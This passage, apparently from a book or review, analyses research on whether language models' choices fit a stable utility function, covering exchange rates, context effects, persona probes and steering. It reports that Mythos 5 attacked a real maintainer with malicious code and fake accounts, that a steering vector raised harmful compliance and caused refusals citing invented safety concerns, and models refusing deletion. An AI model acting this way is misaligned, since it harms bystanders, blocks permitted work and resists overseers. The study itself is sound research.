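The strongest evidence that language models' choices fit a stable utility function comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes (510 by the count of later papers), ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

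The answers to a repeated question often vary. An agent with one fixed number for each outcome would always pick the higher number, so an ordinary utility function can't explain why a model picks the kayak 73 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of each outcome fluctuates along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On each occasion the agent picks the outcome whose utility happens to be higher, so the probability of choosing x over y is

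P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.6, and a horse has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference in means is 0.6 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent. In practice the calculation runs the other way, and a computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best fit the recorded choices.

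This model is flexible, but it can fail to fit an agent's choices. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the model has only two numbers per outcome to account for them. It also implies that if an agent usually picks x over y and y over z, it usually picks x over z. If the choices were coin tosses, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. For the largest language models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted choices held back from the fitting, and were more accurate for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a later paper that also examines whether such rankings motivate models, repeated the fitting on other sets of outcomes, and all 28 of its rankings passed 85 per cent accuracy on held-back pairs.

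Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the individual candidates. The method doesn't guarantee this result, because it estimates the Thurstonian utilities of sure outcomes from how reliably a model picks one over another, which need not be related to the model's attitude to risk. The result is probably the best evidence in the paper, although any gamble whose utility lay between those of its prizes would already be fairly close to the average.

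Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with a stable utility function. They offered models 1,000 dollars now or a different sum later, and found that more capable models discounted the future *hyperbolically*, as people often do. Suppose a model divides the value of money n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It would take 1,000 dollars today over 1,080 in a month, since 1,080 / 1.1 is only 982. If both payments were postponed by a year, it would choose the 1,080, because the payments would be worth 1,000 / 2.2 = 455 and 1,080 / 2.3 = 470. Once the year had passed, it would switch to the 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, because one of the options was always immediate. If the same curve applies when both payments are delayed, a utility function could describe the model's choices on any one day, but the model's ranking of the two payments would change as they came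 closer.

### Always answering "A"

Even the largest models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose one outcome, rather than a sign of inconsistency. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Treating "always A" as a fifty-fifty split also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-back choices.

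This explanation is convincing, but the example doesn't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. An extra dollar would be enough to give a truly indifferent model a preference, whereas GPT-4o would have a preferential gap if it kept answering "A" for every sum from 2,000 to 6,000. The Thurstonian model gives probabilities close to 50% in both cases, so it can fit well even if the ranking is incomplete. Researchers could easily check for a gap by raising the sum a little at a time.

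### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are its *exchange rates*. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Suppose that a is 0.5 for both American and Japanese lives, and that b is 1.15 higher for Japanese lives. Saving N Americans has the same utility as saving one Japanese person when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so N = e^2.3, or about 10. They reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

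These figures are less reliable than the ranking because the logarithm magnifies errors. If the true gap between the two curves in this example were 0.95 or 1.35 instead of 1.15, the exchange rate would be about 7 or 15 instead of 10. A model could rank nearly all the outcomes consistently and still have exchange rates that we can't estimate precisely.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the inequality between countries came partly from forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using 11 of the countries from the original study. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

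This matters to anyone who reads the exchange rates as a considered judgement about what lives are worth. If you are forced to choose which of two strangers to save, your reason for picking one may be far too weak to justify sacrificing ten people for that person. But Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life, and they averaged ratings instead of fitting curves. A sharper test would let GPT-4o choose between saving ten Americans, saving one Japanese person and "No preference". If it values lives equally, it should save the ten, but the reported exchange rate implies that it would be close to indifferent between the ten and the one. Mazeika and colleagues also anticipated that the model might deny any bias if asked outright, so choosing the neutral option could be a polite answer that its other choices contradict.

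### Changing the format and the setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software-engineering records. The resulting utilities correlated strongly each time.

Khan and colleagues got much less reassuring results from opinion surveys. They put 180 questions, such as how important religion is in life, to five leading models. Then they reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). So a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a reversed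 list for a cultural difference. In another experiment, models judged pairs of cover letters that differed in tone, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the apparent preference on several cultural dimensions, and so did calling the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Neither change had a significant effect on attitudes to hierarchy.

The two sets of results are compatible because a correlation depends heavily on how different the outcomes are. A list that includes both an asteroid strike and a kayak will produce a high correlation as long as the model ranks catastrophes at the bottom and cures for diseases at the top, even if it constantly changes the order of outcomes that are close in value. Most survey questions have answers that are close in value.

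Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found this pattern when they changed the task around the question. They used 50 outcomes, many of them modelled on those in *Utility Engineering*, and five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models reasoned briefly before answering. The researchers tested every pair 20 times in each setting and fitted a separate set of utilities to each.

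The overall rankings hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. Big world events, such as nuclear war, had the most stable ranks. Outcomes about animals and human lives changed rank the most, by about three places on average. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none in the other settings.

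A separate experiment suggests that the setting affects models' choices more than ordinary noise does. Models compared 15 countries on traits such as "vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting produced significant disagreement in 37 per cent of comparisons between settings, against 10 per cent for paraphrasing the question and 5 per cent for varying the randomness of the answers. All five models shifted towards countries in the Global South when writing a video blog, and towards the Global North when they had no task. An evaluation without context therefore doesn't give a neutral average over the settings in which people use the model.

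Exchange rates varied more across settings than rankings did. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every setting and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread would appear even if the setting made no difference, because five noisy estimates of the same ratio will differ. Dividing by a utility near zero also exaggerates small changes. If that utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the ratio doubles. This may be why the ratios for the most extreme tenth of pairs changed by a factor of 22 or more. The rate between money and human lives should be more trustworthy, since they measured it against 1 million or 100 million dollars, but it still varied by a factor of 1.89.

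But a model whose rankings differ between settings may not be inconsistent. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. A person writing a script for a video blogger might reasonably make different choices from one helping with a school essay. Some of these shifts would be acceptable under Andrews's rule that a model should be consistent within a role but needn't be across roles. Still, the shifts show that exchange rates measured in one setting are a poor guide to those in another.

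### Making an outcome slightly better

A utility function fitted to 500 outcomes is a list of 500 scores, and it doesn't predict how the model would rank any other outcome. The scores could be orderly for reasons that have little to do with what the model itself values, since a model that had only learned how a sensible person would answer these questions would also produce few circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to measure the rankings Llama 3.3 70B produced when simulating various American politicians. The correlation was 0.98 between the rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce several different rankings, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) has to fit a separate set of utilities to each persona.

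Mazeika and colleagues also found that simple probes could predict the utilities from a model's activations. This shows that the network contains the information, but it would presumably also contain a ranking it had learned as a fact about other people.

A model's preferences would be better evidence of a stable utility function if they extended sensibly to new outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this using the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should normally still prefer A after somebody improves it. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven steps by varying one feature, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. For example, an outcome about receiving a generator could run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6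 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a sensible order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

They then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times each (10 in each order). Each combination of ladder and statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve is *monotone* if it never falls as the outcome improves. For example, win rates of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 form a monotone curve, but they would not if the fifth were 0.40. The table gives the percentage of monotone curves for the models they tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

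| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, and the smallest was more consistent with it than the largest was without it. It made much less difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. Consistency also didn't rise steadily with size. Mini was more consistent than the larger standard model both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0 without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more consistent, but they didn't test this.

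When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the supposedly better one 97 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4 per cent of the time. Even if all of GPT-5.4's mistakes were between neighbouring steps, it would have ordered about 98 per cent of neighbours correctly, yet 41 per cent of its curves contained a dip. Its choices against the 30 statements were therefore often inconsistent with its own direct comparisons. Disagreement about which steps were better may still explain some dips, because in the audit just 9 of the 146 ladders clearly varied only the intended feature, and Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones.

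### How harsh the test is

A curve is monotone only if none of its six steps is a dip. If each step independently had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a dip, only 53 per cent of curves (0.9⁶) would be monotone. Assuming the same independence, the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning avoids a dip at about 91 per cent of steps, and even Nano without reasoning does so at about 80 per cent. The test also treats a fall from 1 to 0.95 like a fall from 1 to 0. Only a fall that crosses one half makes the model's usual choices circular, so that it usually prefers the better version to the original, the original to the statement, and the statement to the better version.

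An agent that fitted the Thurstonian model perfectly could fail too. Suppose the statement's utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the original outcome's has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.8. The agent chooses the original outcome over the statement with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 per cent. If the improved version has a higher mean of 0.9 but a standard deviation of 1.2, the agent chooses it with probability Φ(0.67), or 75 per cent. The curve dips even though the outcome's average utility has risen. A dip is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed utility function than against the fluctuating one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

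Random variation between repeated answers is a weaker explanation, because Ajayi and colleagues set the models' *temperature*, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, so repeated trials should mostly have given the same answer. Many of the dips probably come from how a model reacts to the particular wording of a step. A comparison with people would help, but nobody tested people on the same ladders. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

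In another respect the test is too easy. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of one half at every step, because each outcome is "A" in half of the trials. All its curves would therefore be flat, and it would score 100 per cent. Flat curves can also be sensible, since any generator is better than a nuclear war, but they are little evidence of whether the model tracks improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest percentage of monotone curves but the lowest percentage with a statistically detectable upward trend, at 58 per cent.

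Ajayi and colleagues therefore also checked whether an outcome's position on its ladder helped to predict held-out choices. They scored the predictions by how often a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome got a higher predicted probability than one in which it didn't. The average was 92 per cent, against 66 per cent after they shuffled the steps. The models respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to keep all seven steps in order. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that claims about emergent values deserve some scepticism. Their scepticism is justified for the claim that models have a precise utility function, but their prediction test supports the weaker claim that models tend to favour better outcomes.

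In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) also varied the strength of one consideration at a time, in trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, loss of computing power and similar threats to an AI. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and threat showed what Mikaelson counted as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. But a missing trade-off isn't necessarily incoherent. A model might refuse deletion whatever it was offered in return, and a utility function that gave deletion a very low value would describe those choices exactly. Erratic switching is better evidence against a utility function, and Mikaelson found unstable transitions in about 46 per cent of cases.

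### What would count for or against a stable utility function

To test whether a model has a stable utility function, researchers would have to fix the utilities before seeing the choices used to test them. They could fit utilities to choices among one set of outcomes in one setting, then predict choices that involve improved versions of those outcomes, unfamiliar wording and other settings. If the errors fell almost entirely on pairs with nearly equal utilities, that would support a stable function with some noise. Reversals between outcomes with very different utilities would count heavily against one. For instance, if the fitted utilities implied that a model would save a life rather than receive a car 98 per cent of the time, but it usually took the car when writing a video blog, no reasonable amount of noise would explain the difference.

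The dollar values a model gives should also agree when researchers derive them in different ways. If a model values one flight at 80 dollars more than a second, and the second at 50 dollars more than a third, it should value the first at 130 dollars more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked language models to make similar dollar judgements about flights, apartments and hotel rooms on behalf of a person with stated preferences, and found that no single utility function could summarise their answers. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't show that they lack preferences of their own. It does matter to anybody who wants to use a model to estimate what a customer is willing to pay.

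We could always keep the utility function by adding the setting to the description of the outcome, just as we could make Ben's shopping consistent by letting him care which week it was. "A life saved, in a school essay" and "a life saved, in a video blog" would then be different outcomes with different utilities. This could be useful if a model had only a few settings and we could tell in advance which one applied. If every new prompt needed its own numbers, the function would only list the choices the model had already made.

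## Whether those choices guide what the models do, and whose preferences they are

Suppose a woman would rather see 1,000 strangers rescued than one, and enters an essay competition whose sponsor will pay for a rescue if she wins. Most people would expect her to try harder if the prize is rescuing 1,000 people than if it is rescuing one. If having a preference only means choosing consistently, her ranking counts as a preference whether or not she tries harder. But if a preference is a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, or an interpretation that helps us predict it, a ranking that affects only her answers to questions about rankings hardly counts as one.

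### Writing an essay to save 1,000 lives

The seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, entered competitions like this one. The researchers first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time in four domains. Three domains were about saving various numbers of lives (followers of a religion, citizens of a country, or animals of a species), and the fourth was about political policies. The researchers then used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit a ranking to each model's choices in each domain. On average, these rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They were also sensible, since saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

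Next, the models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. The model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in this outcome, one from the top third of its own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs.

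The researchers also ran three comparisons that didn't depend on the rankings, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference. The table leaves out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a high-ranked outcome | Offers a low-ranked outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Urges the model to make a great effort | Doesn't | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
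| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Says that winning will fund something harmful | Mentions no outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

So the models had room to improve, but offering them an outcome they had ranked highly didn't make them do so. Urging them to make an effort lengthened their essays by about 17 words, while a high-ranked outcome lengthened them by 0.3. Pairs of outcomes with a larger gap in utility didn't produce a reliably larger effect. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better writing than no prize.

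The researchers also counted how many of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Urging effort had a clear effect in 25 of them, and high-ranked outcomes had a clear effect in none. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, which left about 138 decided pairs per combination. After the correction for running 28 tests, a high-ranked outcome would have needed to win roughly 64 per cent of those pairs to show a clear effect. The overall average is more informative. The upper end of its interval is 53.6 per cent, so any average effect on quality is probably small.

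The harmful outcomes made the writing worse even though they were as fictional as the sponsor's prize, so disbelief alone doesn't seem to explain why the models didn't try harder for the prize. Comparing the prize with the harmful outcomes is also more relevant than comparing it with urging effort, which is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Nobody measured where the models would rank the harmful outcomes, though presumably it would be near the bottom. Perhaps models respond to consequences they rank extremely low but not to differences higher up. Or a harmful outcome may trigger a mild version of the refusals that developers train into models, which would have little to do with a ranking.

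Effort may also be a poor test of whether preferences guide a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A ranking could therefore guide what a model recommends without giving it any reason to work harder. The researchers conclude that these rankings aren't desires of the kind that motivate animals. This seems right for the models and tasks they tested, but they didn't test the most capable models.

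### What models say they value

A *stated preference* is what an agent says it would choose, which may differ from the preference its choices reveal. Several groups have reported such a gap in language models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of the gap comes from the way researchers ask.

They gave 24 models two kinds of question about 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get a stated ranking, they asked which of two values mattered more in the abstract. To get a revealed ranking, they used 3,000 moral dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values, and rated the values by their wins and losses, as chess federations rate players. The term "revealed" is used loosely here, because the model only describes what it would do. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

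When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2. When the models could also answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, and Mahajan and colleagues ignored those answers, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. It rose for most other models too, and more capable models now tended to have higher correlations. But when the models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

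The increase suggests that forced answers to abstract questions are partly noise, and that a model's stronger stated priorities do carry over to particular cases. The fall is harder to interpret. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and connecting them in one ranking takes at least 15 comparisons. A model that stays neutral on nine pairs out of ten leaves only 12 comparisons, so its ranking will be mostly guesswork. Some models were at least this neutral, and variants of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. In such cases, a correlation near zero reflects how seldom the models took a side and isn't evidence that they acted against their stated values.

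"Depends" is also often the best answer. Someone who generally puts truthfulness above privacy may still refuse to tell a stranger about a friend's illness without being hypocritical. No single ranking of abstract values could describe all of that person's choices, even if they understood their own values well.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and gave it the dilemmas again. A few models came closer to their stated ranking, but many moved further from it, including all the Claude models. This counts against the view that the stated ranking summarises what guides a model's choices, because on that view a reminder of the ranking should at least not move the choices further from it.

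A far more serious mismatch appeared in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. Its researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would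 harm real people.

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so the attacks alone don't show that Mythos 5 preferred finishing its task to sparing the maintainer. During the attacks it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but this belief probably doesn't explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues call its justifications for the belief invalid, and the attacks didn't become less frequent when the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Whatever the explanation, the model's answer about harm was a bad guide to what it would do.

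### One network, seven rankings

In these experiments, "the model" means a network answering in its default character, the helpful assistant. The same network can adopt other characters, or *personas*, if prompted. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examines what happens inside a network when its persona changes.

The researchers had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests from chat logs and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the network's activations. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87.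 The probe gives a direction in the space of possible activations, which the researchers call the *preference vector*.

They also wrote prompts for six other personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. The rankings differed a great deal. No two of the seven had a correlation above 0.51, and the evil persona's ranking had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15).

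If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have been wrong in the same way. Instead, those predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's own utilities. The researchers also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, it did better than the similarity between the two personas' rankings would suggest. The personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery for representing what they favour, though not all of it. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and when a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions resembled the first persona's preferences more than the second's (0.67 against 0.43, on average over pairs without the assistant).

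To check whether the network uses this information when it chooses, the researchers also tried *steering*. While Gemma read a choice between two tasks, they added a multiple of the preference vector to its activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector they had found with the assistant also worked on the six other personas, moving their choices from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. (They picked the range of strengths after looking at the results, so the exact figures are a little flattering.)

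This is much better evidence of a preference inside the network than a consistent ranking is, because changing an internal state changed the choices as predicted. What the state represents is less certain. Boosting a kind task made the evil persona choose it, which shouldn't happen if the vector makes the model obey its persona's instructions. The state might still mean something like "do this one", without any liking. The researchers can't rule out every such explanation, though the vector does more than settle choices between two tasks. The probe also separates true statements from false ones. Adding the vector throughout raised the share of a set of harmful requests that Gemma carried out from zero to 65 per cent, and subtracting it made the model refuse innocent requests, citing invented safety concerns. That looks like a general signal for good and bad, of which preference between tasks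 is one part.

What counts as good also changes with the persona. The probe scored responses to harmful requests 4.52 points lower than responses to harmless ones when Gemma had the assistant's persona, but 1.15 points higher when it had the evil persona. A second probe, which used a separate model's summary of the same text, showed no such reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

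The results for Qwen were weaker. The gap between harmful and harmless responses shrank under the evil persona but didn't reverse, and steering had no comparable effect. The researchers also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. A probe trained on the assistant then predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences, and vice versa. Larger networks may keep their personas more separate, or training may build a new set of preferences while a prompt only redirects the old one, but two models aren't enough to tell.

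The choice of tasks also matters for comparing this work with the essay competition. Choosing a task and then doing it is behaviour, so a ranking of tasks is much closer to what the model does than a ranking of lives saved in distant countries. Models' preferences among tasks may well guide their actions even if their rankings of world events affect little beyond their answers.

### Actor, character or conversation

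If one network can have seven rankings, whose preferences are they? It would be accurate to say that they belong to the network, which prefers helpful tasks as an assistant and cruel ones as a villain, but this makes the preference a description of how the network responds to prompts.

Some people suspect that a single agent is behind all the personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looked for evidence of one. If every persona were really the assistant, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should err towards the assistant's preferences. The probe's errors leaned towards the assistant's preferences about as much as towards those of the mathematician, the strategist or Aura. This counts against a hidden assistant in Gemma, but we can infer little from it about a hidden agent that doesn't care which maths problem or short story it gets.

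The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan prefers to describe language models as playing roles. A chatbot asked for its favourite season may say autumn and go on to reminisce about falling leaves. If the answer is generated again, it may say spring just as convincingly. Nothing had settled which season the character liked before the answer appeared. Shanahan therefore writes of systems that role-play a distribution of characters at once, whereas an actor would play a single fixed one. On this account, "the assistant wants to help" is like "Hamlet wants revenge". We can properly say it about the character and use it to predict the next scene without committing ourselves to any view about what the performer wants.

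The comparison has limits. An actor has wants of their own apart from the character's, whereas a network may have none. Unlike a character on stage, one with internet access can also harm people, for example by submitting malicious code. The software maintainer had to deal with the code whether Mythos 5 wanted anything or was only playing a hacker.

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues instead, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we are talking to *quasi-agents* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the desire, whether or not it has any experience. This is close to the interpretationism that grew out of Dennett's work, but the prefix "quasi-" avoids the dispute over whether these are real beliefs and desires. In one summary of the view, Chalmers calls the systems "at least"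 quasi-agents, which leaves open whether they are also agents in a fuller sense.

According to Chalmers, the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. This makes practical sense because one model holds many conversations at once, and what a user tells it in one normally has no effect on the others. A company can also run successive replies in the same conversation on different machines. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home, so that one body seems to house two people.

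The two accounts disagree when a user asks the assistant to become a villain halfway through a conversation. If we count by memory, there is one quasi-agent throughout, and it has either changed its desires or begun to pretend. If we count by character, a different character has replaced the assistant. The accounts also disagree about a persona that appears in a thousand conversations. Chalmers counts a thousand quasi-agents, but on the other account the persona could be a single role performed a thousand times.

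The character seems more useful than the conversation for predicting choices. Someone who knew only which conversation with Gemma they were in would be bad at guessing which task it would choose, and much better once they learned that the prompt described a slacker. But the prompt is part of the conversation, so in these experiments the two ways of counting identify the same thing. The sadist that the researchers trained into Qwen fits Chalmers's account less neatly, because its preferences come from the weights and appear in every conversation. Chalmers could reply that people also get many of their desires from genes and upbringing, and those desires are still theirs.

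In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these interactions and largely avoids the interesting problem, because his account leaves out experience. The complaint is fair if the aim is to find out whether anyone is there to be harmed, but it matters much less for predicting what the system will do next. How we count interlocutors also matters for welfare. The researchers who probed Gemma suggest that being a subject of welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences, and that personas are therefore better candidates than models, though they don't claim that either has experiences.

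### When human-like readings predict well

People readily see minds in things that don't have them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall an old experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which participants watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described pursuit, conflict and fear. One evolutionary explanation is that it is safer to mistake a bush for a predator than the reverse. Language models make the same kind of mistake more tempting, because until recently only people could keep up a long and varied conversation. Descartes considered this ability the only reliable outward sign of thought. Freire and colleagues call the resulting illusion *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

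They list 21 concerns about it, grouped as epistemic, affective, normative, societal and related to human agency. The epistemic ones are the most relevant to the study of preferences. Even the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker, and people then attribute to it everything else they expect of speakers. People may then infer that it has feelings because it can plan, although psychologists treat planning and feeling as separate dimensions of how we perceive minds.

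All this explains why people would see human-like wants in a language model even if it had none. As Freire and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model has none.

The models' training also gives us a reason to expect human-like interpretations of them to work. Developers train these models to predict text that people wrote, and most of that text is by or about people who want things. If a character in a story is thirsty, the next paragraph will probably describe a search for water, and a network that couldn't anticipate this would predict text poorly. Someone who treats the model's current character as a person with beliefs and desires is using the regularities that the network learned. This argument doesn't apply to thermostats or to Bostrom's paperclip machine.

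Some of the experiments support this, because their results are what anyone would predict by imagining a person in the model's place. When the researchers told Gemma and Qwen "you adore cheese", the models became more inclined to choose tasks about cheese, and the probes tracked the change closely. Changing one sentence of a ten-sentence biography usually made the probe register a new interest. In the writing competitions, the models wrote better when somebody urged them to try and worse when winning would fund something harmful.

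The same method fails where it relies on facts about people that training needn't reproduce, such as that a person has a single lasting self. We can ask somebody on Monday what they care about and expect it to influence them on Friday, because the same brain carries the concern from one day to the next. A language model starts each conversation without memories of the others unless somebody supplies them, and a paragraph of instructions can replace its tastes. Freire and colleagues add that models' accuracy can decline even within a long conversation.

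Another is the link between saying and doing. People who sincerely say that an act would hurt a stranger are normally less likely to do it, though the link is far from perfect. A network could learn from human writing to produce both sincere statements and considerate acts, each in its usual setting, without one controlling the other. That may be what went wrong with Mythos 5, which answered a question about harm as a thoughtful person would but, when given a half-finished task, took another step towards finishing it. The mismatch is documented, but this explanation of it is a guess.

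Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that people soon lose the impression of talking to somebody when they use ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but keep it through long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that a more convincing performance might only strengthen the illusion. This reply is hard to fault when applied to feelings, but weaker when applied to desires in Dennett's sense, because a system passes Dennett's test if attributing desires to it reliably predicts its behaviour.

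However, the test must be one in which a simpler reading could predict the results better than the human-like one. Before the essay competition, someone who thought of the models as people with causes of their own would have predicted better essays for 1,000 lives than for one. Someone who thought of them as playing a competent writer, and responding mainly to what the prompt asked of that writer, would have correctly predicted no difference.

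## What follows for specifying the goals of AI systems

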